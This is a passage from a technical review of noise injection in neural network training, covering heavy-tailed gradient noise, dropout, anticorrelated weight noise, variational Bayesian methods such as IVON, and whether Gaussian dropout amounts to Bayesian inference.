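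The double-well loss w⁴/4 − w²/2, with minima at −1 and 1, illustrates the shift. In simulations with α = 1.9, the most likely positions were slightly away from the minima, and skew moved them a little further. With α = 1.1, it moved them drastically. Camuto and colleagues also bound the gap between the model's long-run behaviour and a distribution that peaks exactly at the minima. For ordinary gradient steps, the bound becomes infinite, so it can't rule out a large shift, but this doesn't prove that one occurs.

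### Finite moments and infinite variance

The model conflicts with the proved tail bounds. If a distribution satisfies the bound above for any finite r, all its moments are finite, including its variance, but an α-stable distribution with α below 2 has infinite variance.

The difference matters because the sum of many independent errors with finite variance is close to Gaussian, so a small learning rate removes most of the skew. On the loss ½w² with a learning rate of 0.0003, the value in these experiments, the long-run distribution of w has only about 1.6% of the skewness of the individual errors. Sums of α-stable errors keep the same shape however many are added, so in the model a small learning rate does not reduce their skew.

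Camuto and colleagues defend the model as an approximation. They drew 10,000 samples from distributions with r = 0.8, 1 and 2, and found that fitted α-stable distributions matched the tails better than fitted Gaussians. This supports using the model over the range of errors that occur in practice. But all three distributions have finite variance, so a fitted α below 2 is not evidence of infinite variance. Fitting one distribution to the errors of many weights can also exaggerate the tails, because a mixture of Gaussians with different variances has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

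Truly unbounded jumps would be easy to notice. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) reports that, in experiments, deliberately adding power-law noise to the gradients made the weights quickly drift to infinity unless something limited them. The source of heavy-tailed gradients in ordinary training is also unsettled. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), they may instead come from noise whose size depends on the current weights or, in language models, from the uneven frequencies of words.

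The experiments are therefore evidence that skewed, heavy-tailed errors worsen the training loss, but the α-stable theory probably overestimates how far such errors move the weights when the learning rate is small.

### Dropout on small text datasets

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, found the opposite effect on validation data. They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next word on two small text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to guessing among 100 equally likely words, so lower is better.

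Averaging over more dropout draws at each step worsened validation perplexity. Networks trained with 32 draws still overfitted less than networks without dropout, so the average penalty helped, but they did clearly worse than networks trained with one draw.

Wei and colleagues then restored the randomness that averaging had removed. If one draw gives gradient errors with variance V, averaging over k draws leaves V/k. They took the difference between the gradients from two new draws, which has mean zero and variance 2V, and multiplied it by √(½(1 − 1/k)). This adds variance (1 − 1/k)V, bringing the total back to V. Networks trained with four draws plus this noise matched standard dropout.

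The difference between two independent draws is symmetric, so the added noise has no skew. Wei and colleagues also replaced it with noise computed from random signs, which for a given example has neither skew nor heavy tails, and again matched standard dropout. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the size and direction of the fluctuations rather than on the skew or heavy tails that Camuto and colleagues blame for the harm.

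They also replaced dropout entirely, using a penalty with the same structure as R but with each activation's contribution multiplied by its square. The results on Penn Treebank were:

| Training method | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| No dropout | about 120 |
| Weight decay | 112.04 |
| Average penalty | 84.52 |
| Standard dropout | 73.76 |
| Average penalty plus gradient noise | 72.99 |

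The average penalty accounts for about three-quarters of dropout's improvement, and random fluctuations around it account for the rest. The penalty's weighting also matters. Replacing the Hessian of the loss with the identity matrix, which treats every word in the vocabulary alike, gave a perplexity of 108.76, which is hardly better than weight decay's.

The benefit of the fluctuations disappeared with more data. On WikiText-103, which has about 103 million words and symbols, compared with 0.9 million in Penn Treebank, a transformer reached a perplexity of 23.39 with one draw, 23.13 with two and 23.14 with four. On a fifth of the data, the figures were 46.05, 46.07 and 47.40. Wei and colleagues give no spread for these results, but the pattern suggests that the fluctuations act as extra regularisation, which helps mainly when a network would otherwise overfit.

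### Weight noise that cancels itself

Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, compared two ways of adding noise to the weights after each gradient step. The usual method adds a new draw ξ every time, so the noise accumulates. The anticorrelated method adds the new draw and subtracts the previous one:

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − η∇L(wₙ) + ξₙ₊₁ − ξₙ

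where η is the learning rate. Writing zₙ = wₙ − ξₙ turns this into

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − η∇L(zₙ + ξₙ)

which is ordinary weight-noise injection, with the familiar average penalty ½σ² Tr(H).

The simplest example is the loss ½v²|u|², where v is a single number and u is a list of d numbers. Every point with v = 0 is a minimum, and these minima form a valley that is flatter where u is smaller. Without noise, training stops where it first reaches the valley floor. Noise moves v away from zero, which creates a gradient that shrinks u. But if the noise accumulates, it also sends u on a random walk. For small learning rates, each step adds about dσ² to |u|² while the gradient removes only about σ², so in high dimensions the weights drift towards sharper minima. Anticorrelated noise avoids the random walk, so u shrinks.

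Orvieto and colleagues found the same ranking with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using batches of 7,500 images to keep mini-batch noise low and averaging three runs. Anticorrelated noise led to flatter minima and higher test accuracy than accumulating noise or no noise, and no level of accumulating noise did as well. When they added noise only after training had settled in a poor minimum, anticorrelated noise raised accuracy nearly to that of small-batch training.

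This is good evidence for injecting noise into the weights, but it does not isolate the effect of the fluctuations, because they did not train a network on the averaged loss. Their explanation also relies on the average penalty. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) supports that explanation by proving that, in a small-noise limit, the average penalty determines the path and the fluctuations vanish.

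Label noise is a cleaner case because, with squared error, it adds only a constant to the average loss, so any benefit must come from the fluctuations. Orvieto and colleagues cite three works from 2020 and 2021 in which label noise improved generalisation. The noise it adds to each weight's gradient is proportional to the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. In a network v(u·x), it therefore moves v strongly near v = 0 and hardly moves u. This produces the useful pull towards flatter minima without the random walk.

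### Why the results differ

The experiments varied in where they put the noise, how much mini-batch noise they left and what they measured.

| Experiment | Noise | Batch | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camuto and colleagues, averaged draws | Activations | Whole dataset | Training loss | Averaging helped |
| Camuto and colleagues, penalty R | Activations | Mini-batches | Test loss | Penalty beat noise in convolutional networks |
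| Wei and colleagues | Dropout on activations and weights | Mini-batches | Validation perplexity | Averaging hurt on small datasets |
| Orvieto and colleagues | Weights | 7,500 images | Test accuracy | Noise beat no noise |

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the same fluctuations can raise the training loss and lower the validation loss. However, the test results on images still conflict with those on text. The strength of the noise does not explain the conflict. On SVHN, stronger noise made averaging more useful, yet the text networks benefited from the fluctuations at a dropout rate of 0.4, which is equivalent to a multiplicative variance of 0.67. Differences in overfitting are a more likely explanation, because the benefit faded on WikiText-103, but the image experiments did not vary the amount of data.

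### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, show how fluctuations can favour flat minima even when the average penalty does nothing. On the loss ½λw², the curvature λ is the same everywhere, so weight noise adds only a constant to the average loss. With learning rate ρ and N draws of variance σ² per step, their condition for the loss to fall on average can be written as

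λ < (2/ρ) · w² / (w² + σ²/N)

With ρ = 0.1, w = 1 and σ² = 1, a valley becomes unstable above a curvature of 20 without noise, 18.8 with 16 draws and 10 with one. Fluctuations therefore lower the curvature at which a sharp valley becomes unstable.

In neural networks trained on whole datasets, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian tends to rise until it reaches such a limit and then stay near it. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of draws and found that fewer draws led to flatter solutions. Weight noise also improved test accuracy over plain gradient descent in a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, but this comparison combines the explicit and implicit effects. Flatter solutions are also not necessarily more accurate. When Leblanc and colleagues varied the number of weight-noise draws, averaging over the draws neither lowered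 the test error nor clearly raised it.

Ghosh and colleagues replaced Gaussian weight noise with draws from Student-t distributions and found that heavier tails gave flatter networks with better test accuracy. At the same scale, a heavier-tailed Student-t distribution also has a larger variance, so stronger noise may explain part of the gain.

*Explicit Dropout* (Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis, 2026) replaces dropout in transformers with a fixed penalty. The table compares the best version of each method, with scores averaged over five runs. Video scores are mean average precision, and the others are accuracy.

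| Task | Random dropout | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.45 ± 0.41% | 86.38 ± 0.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11 ± 1.23% | 56.81 ± 2.84% |
| Actions in video (Kinetics features) | 64.58 ± 0.33% | 64.68 ± 0.36% |
| Music genres | 85.00 ± 0.86% | 85.78 ± 0.65% |

The penalty did somewhat better than random dropout on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100. The other two differences are within the uncertainty. Agrawal and colleagues also tried more versions of the penalty than of random dropout, which favours the penalty when only the best versions are compared.

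Their penalty differs from the exact average effect of dropout because the derivation treats two copies of the same dropout decision as independent. This gives p² instead of p, where p is the probability of dropping an activation. At their rate of 0.2, the result is 0.04 instead of 0.2, and tuning the penalty's overall strength only partly corrects the error. The results show that a fixed penalty can compete with random dropout on some tasks, but not that the fluctuations cause the remaining differences.

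## When does training with weight noise amount to Bayesian inference?

Training with fixed Gaussian noise on the weights is approximate Bayesian inference if the loss is a negative log-probability and training also uses weight decay. This training learns only the centre of the distribution over the weights, because the user chooses the width, the noise level. Some methods also learn the width from the data, which brings them closer to the full Bayesian answer.

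### The variational objective

Bayes' rule gives the posterior over the weights w, given the training data D:

P(w|D) = P(D|w) P(w) / P(D)

Here P(w) is the prior, and P(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels. P(D), the evidence, is the average of that probability over the prior. Computing it exactly requires integrating over all possible weights, which is infeasible for a network of useful size.

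Variational inference avoids the integral by choosing a simple distribution q(w) and bringing it as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence,

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ln q(w) − ln p(w)]

where E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Putting Bayes' rule into this formula gives

KL(q‖posterior) = E_q[−ln P(D|w)] + KL(q‖prior) + ln P(D)

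The last term does not depend on q, so it is enough to minimise the other two:

F = E_q[−ln P(D|w)] + KL(q‖prior)

F equals −ln P(D) plus the KL divergence from q to the posterior, so it is an upper bound on −ln P(D) and equals it only if q is exactly the posterior. PAC-Bayes bounds on test error combine the same two terms.

With N training examples, −ln P(D|w) is N times the average loss L(w) if the loss is cross-entropy, or if it is half the squared error and we assume the labels have Gaussian noise of variance 1. If q is a Gaussian with mean μ, the first term of F is then N · E L(μ + ε), which is N times the loss that weight-noise training minimises.

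### Noisy weights take fewer bits

Hinton and van Camp derived this objective by counting the information needed to send the training labels to a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights and then its errors, from which the receiver reconstructs the labels. The best network minimises the total length of the message.

Noise seems to make the weights more expensive, since each one now has a mean and a variance. The "bits back" argument shows why it makes them cheaper:

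1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise weight w from q, and encodes it with a code based on the prior. This costs −ln p(w), plus a constant for the rounding.
2. The sender transmits the errors that the network makes with these weights.
3. The receiver, who now has all the training data, runs the same learning algorithm and recovers q. Knowing both q and w, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have carried another message, so they count as a refund of −ln q(w), plus the same constant.

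The average net cost is KL(q‖prior). Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to Wallace in 1990.

For a weight with mean μ and noise variance σ², and a prior N(0, s²), the cost is

ln(s/σ) + (μ² + σ² − s²)/(2s²)

in nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Take s = 1 and μ = 0.5. The weight costs 6.1 bits with σ = 0.01, 2.8 bits with σ = 0.1 and 0.6 bits with σ = 0.5. More noise also makes the network's errors larger and so more expensive to send, and training has to balance the two.

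Hinton and van Camp tried this on the task of predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each molecule. They had very little data, with 105 training examples for a network with 521 weights. The table gives the squared error on 420 test molecules, relative to the error from always guessing the mean.

| Training method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.967 |
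| Weight decay | 0.317 |
| Learned weight noise | 0.286 |

The gain over weight decay is small. Weight decay also reached 0.291 when they increased it gradually and chose its strength using the test data, which they admitted was cheating.

A more serious problem was that the shortest message came from a network whose weights held almost no information and whose predictions were no better than guessing the mean. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for either the description-length principle or their way of describing the weights. To avoid that solution, they first multiplied the weights' description length by 0.05 in the training objective, then raised the factor to 1 in steps.

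### What plain weight noise leaves out

Plain noise injection uses the same variance σ² for every weight and never changes it. With d weights and the prior N(0, s²I), the KL term is

KL = |μ|²/(2s²) + d[ln(s/σ) + σ²/(2s²) − ½]

Only the first part depends on μ. Dividing F by N therefore gives

F/N = E L(μ + ε) + |μ|²/(2Ns²) + constant

The middle term is weight decay, ½δ|μ|², with coefficient δ = 1/(Ns²). For N = 1,000 and s² = 1, δ is 0.001. Conversely, any positive δ implies a Gaussian prior of variance 1/(Nδ). Training with fixed weight noise and any amount of weight decay therefore minimises a valid bound for some prior. Without weight decay, the implied prior is infinitely wide and the bound is infinite.

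A valid bound can still be very loose. With s = 1 and σ = 0.1, the constant is 1.8 nats per weight, or 1.8 million nats for a million weights. Assigning equal probability to ten classes for each of 60,000 images would give a total loss of only 138,000 nats. The constant doesn't affect the best μ, but it matters for choosing σ. At a minimum of the loss, noise only raises the training loss, so without the constant the best noise level would be zero. Plain noise injection omits the constant and leaves the user to choose σ.

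The derivation also requires additive noise. If the noise grows with the weight, the logarithm depends on μ, and cancelling that dependence requires an unusual prior, the log-uniform. A Bayesian prediction averages over q, but practitioners usually switch the noise off after training and so use only the mean of q.

### Learning the noise level from the data

Suppose the average loss has curvature h with respect to one weight, near a minimum. The terms of F that depend on that weight's noise are

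½Nhσ² + σ²/(2s²) − ln σ

The first two grow with the noise and the last one falls. The minimum is at

σ² = 1/(Nh + 1/s²)

With N = 1,000 and s² = 1, a weight with curvature 1 gets σ ≈ 0.03, and a weight with curvature 0.01 gets σ ≈ 0.30. If the loss does not depend on the weight at all, σ stays at its prior value of 1. A smaller learned σ therefore means that the data determine the weight more precisely. If the first two weights have to share one σ, the best value is 0.044, which is about right for the first weight but seven times too small for the second.

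Learning σ also changes the curvature penalty in F. With fixed noise the penalty is proportional to the curvature h, but with the best σ for each weight it is ½ ln(1 + Nhs²), so a hundredfold increase in h adds at most 2.3 nats. This weakens the rescaling objection to flat minima. In the network y = w₁w₂x, changing the weights from (2, 2) to (20, 0.2) multiplies one curvature by 100 and divides the other by 100, but the total curvature penalty only rises from 8.29 to 8.31 nats. The prior still favours the balanced weights, because the sum of their squares is smaller.

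In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, Graves (2011) compared fixed and learned noise. He trained a recurrent network with about 140,000 weights to recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, in the TIMIT recordings.

| Training method | Phoneme error |
|---|---|
| No regularisation | 27.1% |
| Weight decay | 27.4% |
| Fixed noise (σ = 0.075) | 25.4% |
| Fixed noise and Gaussian prior | 24.7% |
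| Learned noise and Gaussian prior | 23.8% |

In the last two rows, training also adjusted the mean and variance of the prior. Training with fixed noise alone eventually led to overfitting, so Graves held back 184 recordings to decide when to stop training. The two methods with a Gaussian prior did not need held-out recordings and trained on all 3,696, about 5% more data, which may explain part of their advantage. He reports no spread, and the test set had only 192 recordings, but the order of the results agrees with the theory.

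Graves estimated each weight's curvature from its squared gradients, which is accurate only if the network models the data perfectly. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) removed this approximation in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. They write each weight as w = μ + σε, with ε drawn from N(0, 1). If ĝ is the ordinary gradient at w, the gradient of the noisy loss is ĝ with respect to μ and ĝε with respect to σ. They add the derivatives of the KL term to these gradients, then update μ and σ. This doubles the number of values to train, but each update needs only one backward pass.

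Their method performed about as well as dropout on MNIST. Unlike Graves, they found that learning the prior made results worse. A prior has few parameters and adapts quickly, so it fitted the poor weights at the start of training and then kept the weights near those values.

### What independent Gaussians miss

All these methods give each weight independent noise. But in real posteriors the weights are usually correlated, because a change in one weight can make up for a change in another.

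Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both inputs equal 1 in all 1,000 training examples. The data then determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. With a prior variance of 1 and label noise of variance 1, the standard deviations are:

| Quantity | Exact posterior | Best independent Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ alone | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| w₁ + w₂ | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| w₁ − w₂ | 1.41 | 0.04 |

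Predictions on inputs like the training data have about the right uncertainty, but for a new input (1, −1), the approximation is about 30 times too confident. A Gaussian with correlations between weights would solve this problem exactly, but for a million weights it would need about 500 billion numbers.

MacKay had told Hinton and van Camp that the correlations were significant in networks trained in the ordinary way. They hoped that training with independent noise would steer the network towards weights that interact less. This is possible to some extent in a deep network, but not in the linear model above, whose curvature is the same everywhere.

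Theoretical work from 2017 to 2022 raised further doubts. It included Coker and colleagues' paper "Wide mean-field Bayesian neural networks ignore the data", where "mean-field" means that the weights are independent. Hinton and van Camp's uninformative solution is an early example of the same kind of failure.

### Cold posteriors

Many practitioners also change the balance between the two terms. They minimise

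λ E_q[L(w)] + KL(q‖prior)

where λ = N gives the Bayesian objective. A larger λ gives a "cold" posterior, which is narrower than Bayes' rule allows. If the weight-decay coefficient δ stays fixed, the target is the ordinary posterior raised to the power λ/N and normalised again. With λ = 10N, the result is as confident as if there were ten independent copies of the dataset and the prior. Hinton and van Camp's starting factor of 0.05 amounts to λ = 20N.

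The resulting q can make good predictions, but it no longer describes what the data and the stated prior imply about the weights. As λ grows, the noise vanishes and training becomes ordinary training with weight decay.

### IVON

Until recently, methods that learned the noise level were hard to use on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) to change this. For each weight, it stores a mean μ, a running average g of the gradient and a running estimate h of the curvature. Each step works as follows:

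1. Compute the noise level σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)) and draw a noisy weight w = μ + σε.
2. Compute the gradient ĝ of the mini-batch loss at the noisy weights.
3. Estimate the curvature from this gradient and the noise: ĥ = ĝε/σ.
4. Update the average gradient: g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ.
5. Update the average curvature: h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).
6. Move the mean: μ ← μ − α(ḡ + δμ)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate and ḡ is g corrected for having started at zero.

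The first two steps are ordinary weight-noise injection. With λ = N and δ = 1/(Ns²), the formula for σ is the one derived above. h also sets the step size, so the mean moves further in directions where the loss is flat.

Step 3 works because the gradient changes with the noise, and changes faster where the curvature is higher. For example, the loss ½w² has curvature 1. With μ = 1, the gradient at the noisy weight is 1 + σε, so ĥ = ε/σ + ε², which averages to the true curvature of 1. But with σ = 0.03, a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 33. Averaging with β₂ = 0.99999 reduces this to about 0.07, while β₂ = 0.999 reduces it only to 0.75. This may be why Shen and colleagues recommend values very close to 1 and warn that 0.999 or 0.9999 can make training unstable.

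Individual estimates can also be negative, which could make the variance negative. The last term in step 5 prevents this by ensuring that h + δ never falls by more than half in one step.

### Results with IVON

Shen and colleagues trained three language models with the GPT-2 architecture on 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Compared with AdamW, a standard optimiser, IVON lowered validation perplexity by 0.2 for the smallest model, to 17.9, and by 0.4 for the two larger ones, to 14.1 and 12.6. The researchers describe the computation required as nearly identical, though the two smaller models took 23% and 19% longer to train with IVON.

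They also trained image classifiers, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. In the table, the calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet gap | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 6.6 | 64.1% | 27.8 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 76.6% | 3.8 | 74.5% | 11.3 |
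| IVON, noise off at test time | 77.3% | 3.5 | 74.5% | 15.2 |
| IVON, average of 64 noisy networks | 77.5% | 2.2 | 75.1% | 2.1 |

On CIFAR-100, IVON with the noise turned off at prediction time was no more accurate than stochastic gradient descent and was worse calibrated. Averaging its predictions over the learned noise made it by far the best calibrated. Most of the benefit there came from using q to make predictions, as Bayesian inference prescribes, and little from the effect of noise on training.

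Good accuracy and calibration do not show that q is close to the true posterior. A 2021 competition tested closeness more directly by comparing predictions with those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of specialised processors. An earlier version of IVON won both tracks. The winning entry combined five separately trained Gaussians, so it could represent a wider range of distributions than a single independent Gaussian can.

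IVON is sensitive to the starting value of h, which sets the initial noise. On CIFAR-10, a small ResNet reached 92.7% accuracy with a starting value of 0.5 (σ ≈ 0.006), 86.7% with 0.01 (σ ≈ 0.04) and chance accuracy, 9.9%, with 0.001 (σ ≈ 0.14). These σ values are for 50,000 training images and negligible weight decay. Shen and colleagues also found that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation.

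### Fine-tuning language models

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the memory and computation needed to fine-tune a large language model. It freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) used IVON to train these corrections for Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion weights. They averaged results over six sets of commonsense questions, with five runs each. BLoB, a rival method, learns the noise with Blundell and colleagues' algorithm.

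| Method | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7 |
| BLoB, noise off | 80.1% | 10.9 |
| BLoB, average of noisy models | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| IVON, noise off | 80.8% | 13.3 |
| IVON, average of 10 noisy models | 80.7% | 10.1 |

IVON was the most accurate, but BLoB was better calibrated. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, IVON raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B from 66.87% to 68.69% when several noisy models produced the answers.

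After training, Cong and colleagues set the 10% of LoRA weights with the largest learned variance to zero, because the data constrain them least. The gains over AdamW therefore reflect both noisy training and pruning. Fixed noise could not identify these weights, so the pruning is a practical use of the learned variances.

### Exploration in reinforcement learning

In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. If every answer is right or every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Sampling words more randomly gives more varied answers without changing which word has the highest probability, but adding noise to the weights can change which word that is.

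Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) used IVON's learned noise for this purpose in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*. They trained two models with seven billion weights on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Source of the 16 answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One model without noise (GRPO, the standard method) | 42.99 ± 0.51 | 45.37 ± 0.35 |
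| One noisy copy | 42.73 ± 0.48 | 46.19 ± 0.37 |
| Four noisy copies, compared separately | 43.22 ± 0.49 | 46.39 ± 0.36 |
| Four noisy copies, compared together | 44.04 ± 0.46 | 46.88 ± 0.38 |

Comparing answers from four noisy copies together gave the best average for both models. The 1.5-point gain for the second model is clearer than the 1.1-point gain for the first. The uncertainties come from sampling eight answers per test problem and do not cover differences between training runs.

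This use of noise has little to do with Bayesian inference about the weights. The objective does not bound any evidence, because the reward-based loss is not the negative log-probability of a fixed dataset. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also describe λ = 10⁹ as a common setting. With N = 17,000 problems, this is about 59,000 times N and makes σ about 240 times smaller than λ = N would with the same h and δ.

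### Mixed results on small networks

Abdennadher and Garner (2026) kept λ = N in *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*, where they trained spiking networks, whose units communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, to recognise spoken words. With IVON, accuracy rose from 98.10% to 99.51% on one dataset and from 77.01% to 79.93% on another. The IVON networks also used smaller batches and no dropout, so the learned noise may not account for the whole improvement.

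IVON did less well in Qchohi and Rossi (2026), *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*. They trained small transformers to infer arithmetic rules from examples. A simpler method, which trains the network normally and then fits a Gaussian to the last layer only, generalised to new rules and new inputs under a wider range of conditions than IVON did.

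Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) report the most negative result in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, which proposes a competing method. They fitted a network with 83 weights to 200 points on a curve and searched a large grid of settings for IVON. With the best settings they found, IVON diverged on 14 of 20 new datasets. On the other six, its median loss outside the range of the training data was 2.11, compared with 0.79 for DMA over all 20.

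The settings were unfavourable to IVON. The grid stopped at β₂ = 0.9999, a value that Shen and colleagues warn about. Herbrich and colleagues also used the whole dataset at every step, so 500 passes through the data gave only 500 updates. With β₂ = 0.9999, the starting value of h still has 95% of the weight in the running average after those updates, which leaves little opportunity to learn the noise level. Herbrich and colleagues also describe h as an average of squared gradients, which is how some older methods estimate curvature. If their code computes h this way, they tested a relative of IVON rather than IVON itself.

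The failures are still a warning that IVON can need careful tuning even on a tiny problem. It could do well when it converged. On the dataset that Herbrich and colleagues plot, its loss outside the training range was −0.40, compared with 0.54 for DMA.

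## Is Gaussian dropout Bayesian inference?

Gaussian dropout works as a regulariser, but the argument that it performs Bayesian inference has serious gaps. The method can lower test error even if that argument is flawed, and neither lower test error nor a valid derivation would guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates.

### The weight distribution and its prior

Gaussian dropout with noise variance α makes a weight θ act like a random weight drawn from N(θ, αθ²). Kingma and colleagues treat this distribution as the approximate posterior q. In most of their analysis, they give each weight its own noise.

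Gaussian dropout minimises only the average loss, whereas variational inference also minimises the KL divergence from q to the prior. The two procedures agree if this KL term does not depend on θ. To find a prior with that property, write w = θr, where r is the random factor. Multiplying r by θ stretches its distribution, which adds −ln|θ| to the average of ln q(w). The average log prior has to contain the same −ln|θ|, so that it cancels in the difference. A prior density of C/|w| does this, since

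ln(C/|w|) = ln C − ln|θ| − ln|r|

Kingma and colleagues argue that no other prior makes the KL term independent of θ. With the prior N(0, 1) and α = 1, for example, the KL term is lowest at |θ| ≈ 0.71, so it would push small weights away from zero.

The density C/|w| is the log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude the same probability, so a weight is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 1 and 10. This matches the scale invariance of multiplicative noise. Kingma and colleagues relate the prior to the floating-point format, which stores a number as a few significant digits and an exponent. On this reading, the KL term limits how many significant digits each weight can carry.

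### Learning the dropout rate

If α is fixed, the KL term is constant and the Bayesian derivation does not change training. The derivation becomes useful in variational dropout, where α is learned along with the weights. The KL term falls as α rises, so minimising it pushes α up, while minimising the loss usually reduces the noise.

Kingma and colleagues capped α at 1 because larger values made the gradients too noisy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, learned dropout rates did at least as well as fixed rates. The gain was largest in small networks, which learned to use less noise. Dividing the KL term by 3 improved results further, although this gives a cold posterior with λ = 3N.

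Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed the cap on α and gave every weight its own value. To reduce the gradient noise, they wrote the weight as θ + σε, as Blundell and colleagues had, and trained θ and σ instead of θ and α. This leaves the weight's distribution unchanged, but the derivative with respect to θ no longer contains a random factor of size √α.

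Many values of α then grew very large, which in effect deleted the corresponding weights. In linear regression with one weight, if the best value without noise is 3, the best value with noise is 3/(1 + α). At α = 20, the weight is 0.14 and its noise variance is 0.41. At α = 1,000, the weight is 0.003 and the variance is 0.009, so both approach zero as α grows.

Molchanov and colleagues set a weight to zero at test time if ln α exceeded 3, which is equivalent to a drop rate above 95%. LeNet-5 on MNIST kept one weight in 280, and its error was 0.75%, compared with 0.80% for the original network. A larger convolutional network on CIFAR-10 kept one in 48, and its error stayed at 7.3%. Training from random weights often deleted too many weights early on, so the larger networks had to start from pretrained ones.

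Molchanov and colleagues also trained networks on random labels. Networks with ordinary dropout memorised the labels, whereas variational dropout removed every weight and gave a constant prediction. They suggest that variational dropout penalises memorisation, but say that this needs more investigation.

### A posterior with infinite mass

The log-uniform prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite whatever the value of C. Some improper priors still give a proper posterior, because the data rule out the regions with infinite mass. But Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, prove that the posterior here is also improper if the probability of the data is continuous and above zero when some weight equals zero. Standard networks meet this condition, since setting one weight to zero rarely makes the observed labels impossible.

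Their example is a classifier with one weight, which gives the label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The only observation has x = 1 and label 1. The posterior is proportional to

(C/|w|) · 1/(1 + e^(−w))

Near w = 0 the second factor is about ½, so the interval from 0.01 to 0.1 contributes about ½C ln 10. So does the interval from 0.001 to 0.01, and each of the infinitely many tenfold intervals below it. For large positive w the second factor is close to 1, so each further tenfold interval adds about C ln 10. The integral is therefore infinite at both ends, and no constant can scale it to 1.

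A second observation with x = 1 and the opposite label would fix the problem for large weights, because it would make large weights of either sign very unlikely. But the data would still have nonzero probability at w = 0, so the mass there would still be infinite. The posterior mean and the most probable weight are therefore undefined, and variational inference has no posterior to approximate.

### Truncating the prior

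Computers store numbers only within a finite range, so an obvious remedy is to restrict |w| to lie between a smallest value m and a largest value M. This prior is proper. Hron and colleagues show that the resulting posterior depends heavily on the limits. In their example, when m is small and M is large, the posterior mean is approximately

(M − 1.39) / ln(M/m)

| Smallest size m | Largest size M | Posterior mean of w |
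|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 256 | 23 |
| 1/2,048 | 2,048 | 134 |
| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 256 | 0.37 |

The first two rows use the ranges that Kingma and colleagues give for single- and double-precision numbers. Changing the number format would raise the posterior mean almost sixfold with the same data. Hron and colleagues show that widening the limits in different ways can make the mean approach zero, any positive number or infinity. The limits are therefore real assumptions about the weights and need their own justification.

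### Penalised maximum likelihood

Training still works because the infinite part of the problem never reaches the gradient. Hron and colleagues derive an exact formula for the KL term. Apart from a constant, it depends only on

u = θ²/(2σ²) = 1/(2α)

and it rises steadily with u. Training therefore minimises the average loss plus a finite penalty on weights that are large relative to their noise. Hron and colleagues call this penalised maximum likelihood, since it looks for weights that fit the data well subject to a penalty.

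The penalty can explain the deleted weights and the random-label result without reference to a posterior. On this reading, however, the width of q does not describe the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data, and the objective does not bound the evidence. The description-length argument also fails, because an improper prior gives no finite code length. The advantage is that the penalty has no correct strength, so dividing it by 3 is as legitimate as any other choice.

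An earlier workshop paper, *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017), suggested that training θ and σ separately might partly explain why Molchanov and colleagues found so much sparsity. With separate training, the penalty reaches its minimum at θ = 0 with finite noise, whereas with θ and α it only approaches its minimum as α grows. The cap on α probably mattered more, because Molchanov and colleagues also obtained sparse networks with the original parameters once they removed the cap, though training was slower and fewer weights disappeared.

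### Noise that stays on a line

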